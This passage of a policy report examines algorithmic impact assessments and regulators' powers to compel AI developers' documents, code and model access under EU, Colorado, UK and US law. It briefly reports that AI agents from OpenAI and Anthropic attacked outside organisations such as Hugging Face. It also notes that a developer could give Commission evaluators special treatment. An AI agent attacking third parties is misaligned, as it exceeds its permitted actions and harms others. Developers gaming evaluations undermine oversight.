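average deduction for White applicants = 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points

Black applicants would start 4.5 points behind on average, even if every one of them had always paid on time. The developer could estimate this gap from census figures before training a model.

To measure the deduction's effect, the developer has to run the score on past tenants whose ethnicity it knows. European law allows this only under the strict conditions described earlier. Suppose 54% of the Black tenants and 72% of the White tenants are accepted, for an impact ratio of 0.75. Without postcode, the figures are 63% and 70%, and the ratio rises to 0.90. If 92% of the accepted tenants paid on time with postcode in the model and 91% without it, including postcode helps landlords little and keeps many Black applicants from getting a home. A developer that wanted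 to keep postcode in the model would have to justify doing so in writing.

Dropping postcode might not be enough, because past eviction cases can also act as a proxy for race. Peter Hepburn, Renee Louis and Matthew Desmond (2020), in *Racial and Gender Disparities among Evicted Americans*, found that Black people made up about 20% of adult renters in the places they studied but about 33% of the people landlords took to court for eviction. The developer therefore has to test the whole score again after each change.

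The question about mitigations is the easiest to answer with words alone. A developer can cite the landlord's final decision as a mitigation, but a landlord who reads only the ten highest-scoring applications out of 80 has left most of that decision to the software. The sign-off is also weak if the developer sees the results before it sets a limit. A director who hasn't already agreed not to launch with a ratio below 0.8 can usually find a reason to accept 0.75.

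### Who writes the assessment, and can it stop a launch?

Environmental assessments, on which AI assessments are modelled, do not themselves block harmful projects. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the federal law requiring them forbids only uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. Most duties to assess AI work similarly, though some also let an outsider object.

| Duty | Who writes it | Who sees it | Can it stop a launch? |
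|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, often the deployer | The regulator, if it asks or if a high risk remains | Yes, if the organisation reports a high risk and the regulator objects |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The federal department that will use the system | The public | Systems at the two highest risk levels need senior approval |
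| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | A market regulator, which receives the results | The deployer must finish it before first use but needs nobody's approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The developer | Regulators, on request | The developer may not sell the system until it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| California privacy risk assessment | The business that uses the personal data, including some that train models | The regulator, which gets a summary and can demand the full report | Only if the business itself decides that the risks outweigh the benefits |

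The oldest of these duties is in Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people, including when an organisation bases important decisions about them on extensive automated profiling. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. It should ask the people affected for their views "where appropriate", but does not have to publish anything.

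If a high risk remains after those measures, the organisation has to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. However, the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it rates the risk as medium, it doesn't have to consult the regulator, which may never learn that the assessment exists.

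Canada replaces some of this judgement with a score. Since 2020 federal departments have had to complete an online questionnaire before they use software to make, or help to make, decisions about people. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The tool turns the risk answers into a percentage and assigns one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system that scores 55% would otherwise be at Level III:

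adjusted score = 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47, or Level II

At Level III, a person must make the final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Neither Level III requirement applies at Level II, so a department can avoid having a person make the final decision if its answers about consultation and data quality, which it scores itself, are good enough.

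The Canadian system improves on the GDPR's by requiring departments to publish the results of their assessments and to keep the right to test a supplier's software when an audit or investigation requires it. But the system covers only the federal government, so a vendor that sells tenant-screening scores to private landlords can ignore it.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, rather than their developers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or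 to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool is exempt, and so is a private landlord who uses a tenant score, unless that score amounts to a credit score.

Article 9 makes the developer responsible for testing, and an Article 27 assessment does not have to include test results. The developer must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use, and must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Before sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. This is close to the sign-off in the example, but the developer chooses the measures and thresholds itself, and for most high-risk uses outside biometrics no independent body checks its work before sale.

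The EU's July amendment postponed both duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, Article 35 of the GDPR is the main EU law that makes a deployer assess a hiring tool before using it.

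California's privacy regulations apply directly to some developers. They require a business to assess the risks before it uses personal data to train a system for significant decisions, and before it uses such a system. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026, and must send their first summaries to the state privacy agency by 1 April 2028. A senior manager must confirm under penalty of perjury that the business completed the assessments. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for a full assessment, the business must provide it within 30 days. An earlier draft would have banned processing whose risks outweighed its benefits, but the final regulations describe preventing such processing only as the goal of an assessment.

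California's rules for automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, exclude many systems. They apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only if the software makes the decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses covered by the rules must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. They need not offer either for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer would need evidence to claim this exemption, which gives it a practical reason to test the tool.

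### When the deployer lacks the answers

A landlord who buys a vendor's score, like an employer who buys a hiring tool, cannot see why the model gives certain postcodes lower scores or whether the vendor tried a version that left postcodes out. If 500 landlords buy the score, each may have to assess it, and most will probably copy the vendor's brochure.

South Wales Police wrote a data protection impact assessment for its use of live facial recognition, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not interfere with people's right to privacy. The force had also never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer refused to reveal its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The court understood the refusal but held that it did not excuse the force from its own legal duty to check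 for bias.

Lawmakers have tried to make developers share information with deployers. The EU AI Act requires developers to supply instructions that cover a system's limits and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. In California, a business that supplies a decision system to another must pass on the facts its customer needs for a risk assessment, but only those it already has. Neither rule lets a deployer require the developer to run new tests.

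It would make more sense for the developer to test the design once, for all its customers, and for each deployer to assess what is particular to its own use, such as the passing score and the local applicants. Colorado passed a law that came close to this, then repealed it before it took effect.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state AI law in the US. It covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

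Developers had to give deployers enough documentation to complete an impact assessment, including information about testing. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system within 90 days of deployment and repeat the assessment every year, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Anyone who discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the Attorney General, who could also demand the developer's documentation. In the tenant example, the vendor's figures would have reached the landlord, and the state could have asked for both companies' documents.

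Technology firms, venture capitalists and business leaders said the law would hold back innovation, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami write in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that critics also thought it unworkable and especially hard on small companies. Almost as soon as Governor Polis had signed the law, he, the bill's sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser wrote a letter promising to change it, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

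Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed twice in 2025, and lawmakers agreed only to delay the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a working group appointed by Polis agreed unanimously on a narrower law. Polis signed it as Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May, replacing the old law before it took effect. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of the first, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

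### What developers in Colorado must still document

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the state. Chambers notes that it also removes the Attorney General's power to demand a developer's documentation within 90 days. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires a developer to give each deployer:

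- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the deployer needs to write notices to the people affected

Developers must also tell deployers about important updates, and keep version numbers, change logs and the notices they sent for at least three years.

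The word "known" weakens this list considerably. If the vendor of the tenant score never compares Black and White applicants, it has no known disparity to disclose. The 2024 law required deployers to consider reasonably foreseeable discrimination, so a company could not use its own ignorance as an excuse in the same way. Under the new law, a company is also not a developer if someone builds its component into a decision system without its actual knowledge. The maker of a general-purpose model inside the tenant score might therefore have no obligations to the vendor.

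Applicants have more protection than they would in New York. A landlord must post a notice before using the score. If the score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain what part the score played and how the applicant can find out the name of the tool, its version and its developer. The applicant can correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The law also covers tools with less influence than New York's does, because the output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor.

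Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the Attorney General's draft rules of August would require landlords and other deployers to give specific reasons for a rejection, and would bar human reviewers from using an automated decision tool to help them. A vendor that builds its product on another company's decision system would have to obtain that company's documentation and pass it on. But each of these notices concerns a single applicant, and no one has to calculate the impact ratio, so a renter could learn that postcode counted against them without learning that it counted against most Black applicants.

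### The argument over the replacement

Supporters of the new law ranged from the ACLU of Colorado to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. According to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, they thought it would hold companies responsible for discrimination without driving the industry to other states. A coalition of progressive and labour groups was "cautiously optimistic". Rodriguez told reporters that "everybody lost and everybody won", and would have liked stronger consumer protection.

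The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many likely users of these tools, and left individuals unable to sue under it. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a problem before facing enforcement, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

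One defence of the new law is that lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws may still lead companies to test their AI systems. In these lawsuits, courts must now divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies may therefore run the tests that the legislature no longer requires, to show that they took reasonable care.

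This is plausible for a large vendor with a lot to lose. But it depends on rejected applicants being able to sue, and they would need evidence of a disparity that nobody is required to measure. The notices could help a little, because a lawyer who collected them from many renters could see that one vendor was behind the rejections.

At a hearing on 26 October, EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least 12 more months before companies have to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind future decisions and doesn't define those terms.

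### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. It argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated the First Amendment by requiring AI outputs to conform to the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the suit and argued that a duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Levi and Ghaemmaghami say this was the first time federal authorities had joined a case against a state AI law.

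Colorado Attorney General Weiser agreed to delay enforcing the state's 2024 law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), of 27 April, bars him from enforcing that law or any replacement passed in the same session, or opening an investigation, until the court has ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The bar covers alleged violations up to 14 days after that ruling, by any company, since the order does not limit it to xAI.

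xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* gave a deadline of 11 June, but the order counts from the rules, not from the new law.) Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December. xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the court would then need time to decide. A landlord that sent no notices in January would be breaking the law, but under the order the state could not penalise it.

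The court may also have little left to decide. EPIC points out that the legislature has repealed many of the provisions xAI objected to. The suit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### Do assessments change systems?

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of how organisations carry out privacy assessments and concluded that there was still too little evidence on whether the assessments work. The studies contradicted one another, and many had weak methods. The effects are hard to study because the best assessments can leave the least evidence. For example, a company that drops a harmful variable at the planning stage may leave no trace of it.

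Canada publishes federal impact assessments, but it is still hard to tell whether they change what departments do. Departments do not always complete them. In 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used hiring software from two companies without first doing an assessment. A register that Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published in 2024 listed 303 uses of AI and automation by Canadian public bodies, when federal departments had published only about 20 assessments. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the register includes cities, provinces and tools that the federal rule does not cover. Even a published questionnaire mostly shows the finished answers, so a reader can't tell what the department would have done without the assessment.

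Snap released a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat users in 2023. That October, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to teenagers, and threatened to order it to stop offering the chatbot. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. My AI stayed available throughout, and it is unclear how much the chatbot itself improved.

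Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that assessments often become paperwork because companies interpret a legal duty through their existing habits and interests, chiefly avoiding liability and getting products out. A compliance team writes a template, and completing it comes to count as compliance. Something similar happened after the Civil Rights Act, when employers set up anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures and courts came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, whether or not they worked. At the tenant-score company, an engineer might fill in the form a week before launch, when removing postcode would mean retraining and retesting the model.

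In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the "impacts" in an assessment are what experts have agreed to measure, which may be quite different from the harms people experience. The tenant-score company might report an impact ratio and consider its assessment complete. A rejected family may care more about the application fees it keeps paying, or about having to move its children to another school. Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected to help decide what counts as an impact, because otherwise companies will measure what is convenient. Most of the laws described above make consultation optional or do not mention it.

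### Assessments as evidence

Selbst still supports assessments because they have a second purpose, which they can serve even when a company makes only a half-hearted effort. They record what the developer considered, what it tested and why it made its choices. Regulators and lawmakers usually know much less about these systems than developers do, and can learn from these records what good practice looks like.

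The record can also help to establish responsibility. If the vendor's March assessment gives a ratio of 0.75 with postcode and 0.90 without it, and the vendor kept postcode anyway, an investigator does not have to reconstruct the decision years later. An empty section on tests is also useful, because it shows that the vendor didn't run any. The Court of Appeal could criticise South Wales Police's reasoning because the force had written it down.

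Engineers who expect an opposing lawyer to read their assessment may be tempted to leave out doubts, and a company can route the work through its own lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. A law could counter this by treating a missing test as worse than a bad result that the developer tried to fix. Colorado's 2024 law did a little of this by presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it completed the required assessments and other steps.

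The AI Act makes developers of high-risk systems keep their technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market, compared with three years in Colorado. The pymetrics study appeared seven and a half years after the first application in its data. If an investigator started that late, a Colorado company could already have lawfully deleted most of its early records. Colorado also requires version numbers and change logs, which New York's audits often lack, but these would help an outsider track bias only if someone had also calculated the ratios.

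## What can a regulator force a developer to hand over?

The vendor of the tenant score would be unlikely to volunteer an assessment showing that it knew using postcodes kept Black applicants out. An auditor hired by the vendor can see the assessment only if the contract allows it. A regulator usually starts by asking the vendor to provide it voluntarily, but can also demand it and punish the vendor for hiding it or lying about it. These powers extend only as far as the law the regulator enforces.

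### From a question to a fine

Investigations tend to escalate in roughly the following order.

| Step | Usual trigger | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | A complaint, a news report or routine supervision | Decline, which may prompt a binding demand |
| Binding demand for information | A suspected breach, or informal answers that leave gaps | Ask for a narrower demand or more time, or challenge it in a court or tribunal |
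| Inspection | Signs that the company is withholding records or may destroy them | Insist on a judge's permission where the law requires it |
| Model testing | Documents that do not settle how the model behaves | Object to the scope, or to a tester with a conflict of interest |
| Order to change or withdraw the system | Evidence of a breach or a serious risk | Dispute the evidence, offer binding commitments or appeal |
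| Fine | A breach of the law, or a refusal to obey an earlier demand | Answer the findings, then appeal |

Few authorities have all six powers, and an authority can skip steps. For example, it may start with an inspection if it suspects a company of shredding files. But the early steps help justify the later ones, because courts expect officials to use no more power than they need. An official who starts by demanding source code will struggle to explain why documents would not have been enough.

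### EU powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives regulators some of the most detailed powers. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid model in which member states and the European Commission share enforcement. The Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. These developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

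The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and says formal powers may follow if the talks are not sufficient.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and, where applicable, how it looked for bias in the data. The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for any mistakes.

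If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks with large effects across the EU. The usual trigger for this is a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their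 behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law. That can bring a quicker remedy, but it leaves people who were harmed without an official finding to rely on in court.

*Article 101* allows fines for breaking the rules, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a requested measure. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum depends on its worldwide turnover in the previous year:

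maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of turnover

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with €200 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. The same 3% applies to everything the article covers, including refusing information or access, for which Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1%.

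### Access during a model evaluation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what officials can ask for in an evaluation. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may demand:

- interfaces through which its own programs can query the model
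- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- internal access, including every level of access that the developer's employees have

Outside evaluators, including METR's at OpenAI, have rarely had anything like this.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot demand the weights unless that purpose calls for them. Its decision must state the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use. The developer must not impose any technical or other limit that materially impedes the evaluation.

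The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions, but the developer could still give the evaluators special treatment, because it knows which connection it set up for the Commission.

The Commission can run the evaluation with its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can choose experts through an open call or ordinary procurement, or from a standing list or the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. This is a weakness in the rule, though a strict ban might leave hardly anyone who knows how to test frontier models.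 Experts must declare their interests and show that they can keep the material secure.

A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. This is much stronger independence than Illinois requires, since developers there hire their own auditors. But the Illinois audit happens every year, while the Commission may never evaluate a particular model.

### How a developer can defend itself

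Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. A draft from March had allowed 14, according to the law firm CMS's note *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

The developer can read the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share it with the developer's staff. No one outside the Commission can read its internal papers.

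The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer can also go to the EU courts before any fine, for example to challenge a decision requiring it to hand over its model weights. It normally has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

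The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, which is useful against a practice that takes years to discover. Any court case about the decision pauses the period. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission sent a request in August 2031, it would have until August 2036 to impose a fine.

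### Data and code behind high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, supervise most high-risk AI systems, including most hiring tools. The AI Office has little role in supervising those tools. The authority is normally the financial regulator for systems that banks use in their financial services, and usually the data-protection authority for police systems.

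The European Commission's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to the developer's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient. The second condition does not apply to the source code of a general-purpose model.

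The restriction may matter little in a bias investigation. Without reading any code, an authority could see from the training data that a vendor based its idea of a good employee on firms that hired mostly men. Records of real decisions would be even more useful. The Act requires developers to hand over automatic logs that they control, but it sets a minimum retention period of only six months. If an investigator arrives two years after a suspicious hiring round, the vendor may have lawfully deleted the logs.

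Under general EU product law, market surveillance authorities can also make unannounced inspections and acquire products under a cover identity. An authority could therefore pose as an ordinary employer, open an account and submit invented job applications to test the product without the vendor's knowledge.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement. New York's experience suggests that few applicants will know enough to complain. A company facing an adverse decision generally has at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent, and can then appeal to a national court.

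### What equality bodies can ask for

The national bodies that enforce equality law can recognise discrimination but often lack the means to inspect software. The AI Act is meant to connect them with authorities that can inspect it. According to *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a public body that protects fundamental rights can obtain information and documents it needs for its work.

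The original version of the EU AI Act let equality bodies request documents about the listed high-risk uses and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the July amendment, they have had to send requests to that authority, which must obtain the documents from the developer or deployer if it does not already have them. Requests are no longer limited to the listed uses, but equality bodies now depend on the authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. According to the amendment's preamble, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

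If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. This could be the most valuable power in the Act for finding discrimination, because a test can produce measurements that the developer never made or avoided making, such as impact ratios.

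Articles 74 and 77 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they will have little effect until the postponed duties on high-risk systems begin, which for hiring tools is in December 2027. Until then, a developer might not have written the documents that the authorities are entitled to read.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The July amendment also changed who supervises some systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if one company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The office also has sole charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The first rule has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the police, the courts and many financial services. The table shows how this would work for a hiring tool that isn't covered by those exceptions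 or part of such a platform or search engine.

| Company | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A model developer that sells its own hiring tool | AI Office |
| A vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model | National authority |
| The developer of that underlying model | AI Office |
| An employer that buys either tool | National authority |

A large developer no longer has to deal with 27 national authorities over the same product. But the AI Office would study the design of the developer's hiring tool, while national authorities would supervise the employers, who know which applicants got jobs. The evidence would therefore be split between regulators, as it already is between developers and deployers.

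A national authority with good reason to suspect a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must tell it within four months whether it will. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a vendor's tool because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the Office must pass on any information it considers relevant. An auditor in New York who suspects that the model inside a hiring tool caused a disparity has no such help.

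The amendment also clarified how the AI Office can investigate the systems that only it supervises. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office can send a company a simple request, which the company may ignore but must not answer misleadingly, or a decision, which it must answer. The Office can also order a company to preserve data, give access to its system and explain how the system works.

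AI Office staff can also enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees, and seal rooms or files. They must tell the national authority first, and the police can help if the company obstructs them. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

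The AI Office can charge a company that has broken the rules for the cost of the investigation, as Orrick notes. It can also impose a penalty for every day a company refuses to cooperate, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion a year, that is:

maximum daily penalty = 0.05 × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million

These inspection powers apply to AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering premises to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. But most frontier developers also sell their own chatbots, which are AI systems, so the AI Office could inspect their EU offices if it suspected that a chatbot broke the rules on systems.

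### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 developers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

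The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer, warns that this title could mislead developers. Article 75a lets a company leave a simple request unanswered, but under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" the information. Article 101 makes a failure to comply punishable, so a developer that relied on the title could be fined.

The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, including Hugging Face. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on which models were involved and whether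 the public could already use them.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened to go further, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on questions to the two companies. None of these reports mentions a compelled evaluation, a recall or a fine, and none of the questions they describe concerns discrimination.

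Four months is too short to conclude that the powers are weak. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers over large platforms but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

### Notices from UK regulators

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the ICO relies on data-protection law. It can send an information notice that requires a company to answer questions. The company can appeal to a tribunal and normally does not have to answer until the appeal is over. In urgent cases the ICO can require a reply within 24 hours.

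An assessment notice lets the ICO enter premises, examine documents and equipment, watch how the company processes data, and interview staff. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the power to make a company commission and pay for a report by a person the ICO approves, which amounts to a compulsory audit. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

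The ICO often gets the information it wants without issuing a notice. For example, suppliers of AI recruitment tools agreed to audits that it published in 2024. Its powers apply only where personal data is involved. They easily cover hiring tools, which process applicants' personal data, but a developer could argue that a finished model contains none.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, can demand documents, written information and oral evidence. Before it investigates a particular company, it must suspect that the company has broken equality law, which is difficult if nobody has measured the outcomes. It can also compel evidence through a broader inquiry into a sector, which doesn't require such a suspicion.

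### Demands from US authorities

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony. In 2023 it authorized these demands in AI investigations for ten years. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, generally within 20 days. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

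The FTC can also study an industry without suspecting any company of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It could use the same power to ask the ten largest hiring vendors for selection rates by race, and so examine many employers at once, as researchers did with pymetrics. But the FTC mainly enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices and has no general authority over job discrimination. The EEOC has that authority and can subpoena evidence relevant to a formal charge, but it no longer pursues disparate impact.

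State attorneys general can usually demand documents under consumer-protection laws that predate AI. Texas has gone further and listed what an AI company must supply. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, the Attorney General can respond to a complaint by demanding:

- a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
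- the type of data used to train it
- the categories of data it takes in, and its outputs
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- how the company monitors it and protects users after release
- any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation

The Texas statute lists what an official can demand, so the official doesn't have to guess what a developer keeps. The last item is broad enough to cover internal test results, but the others mostly cover summaries. They also cover only metrics the company already uses, so, as in Colorado, a vendor that has never compared groups has no comparison to report. The statute bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A Texas investigator who found an impact ratio of 0.60 would therefore still need evidence that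 the company intended to discriminate. The company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

The federal government has separately gained access to top models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access up to 30 days in advance, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The arrangement concerns security, not discrimination, so a model could pass through it without anyone checking whether it marks down older job applicants.

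### Why a strong power can produce little

A regulator has to know what to ask for. Suppose it asks the tenant-score vendor for its tests of the released version. The vendor can answer truthfully and completely without revealing that it also tested a version without postcode and found a much higher impact ratio. METR had a similar problem with its first batch of transcripts at OpenAI. Interviews help because an engineer may mention a test that officials hadn't heard of. An early order to preserve data also helps because it gives officials time to work out the right questions.

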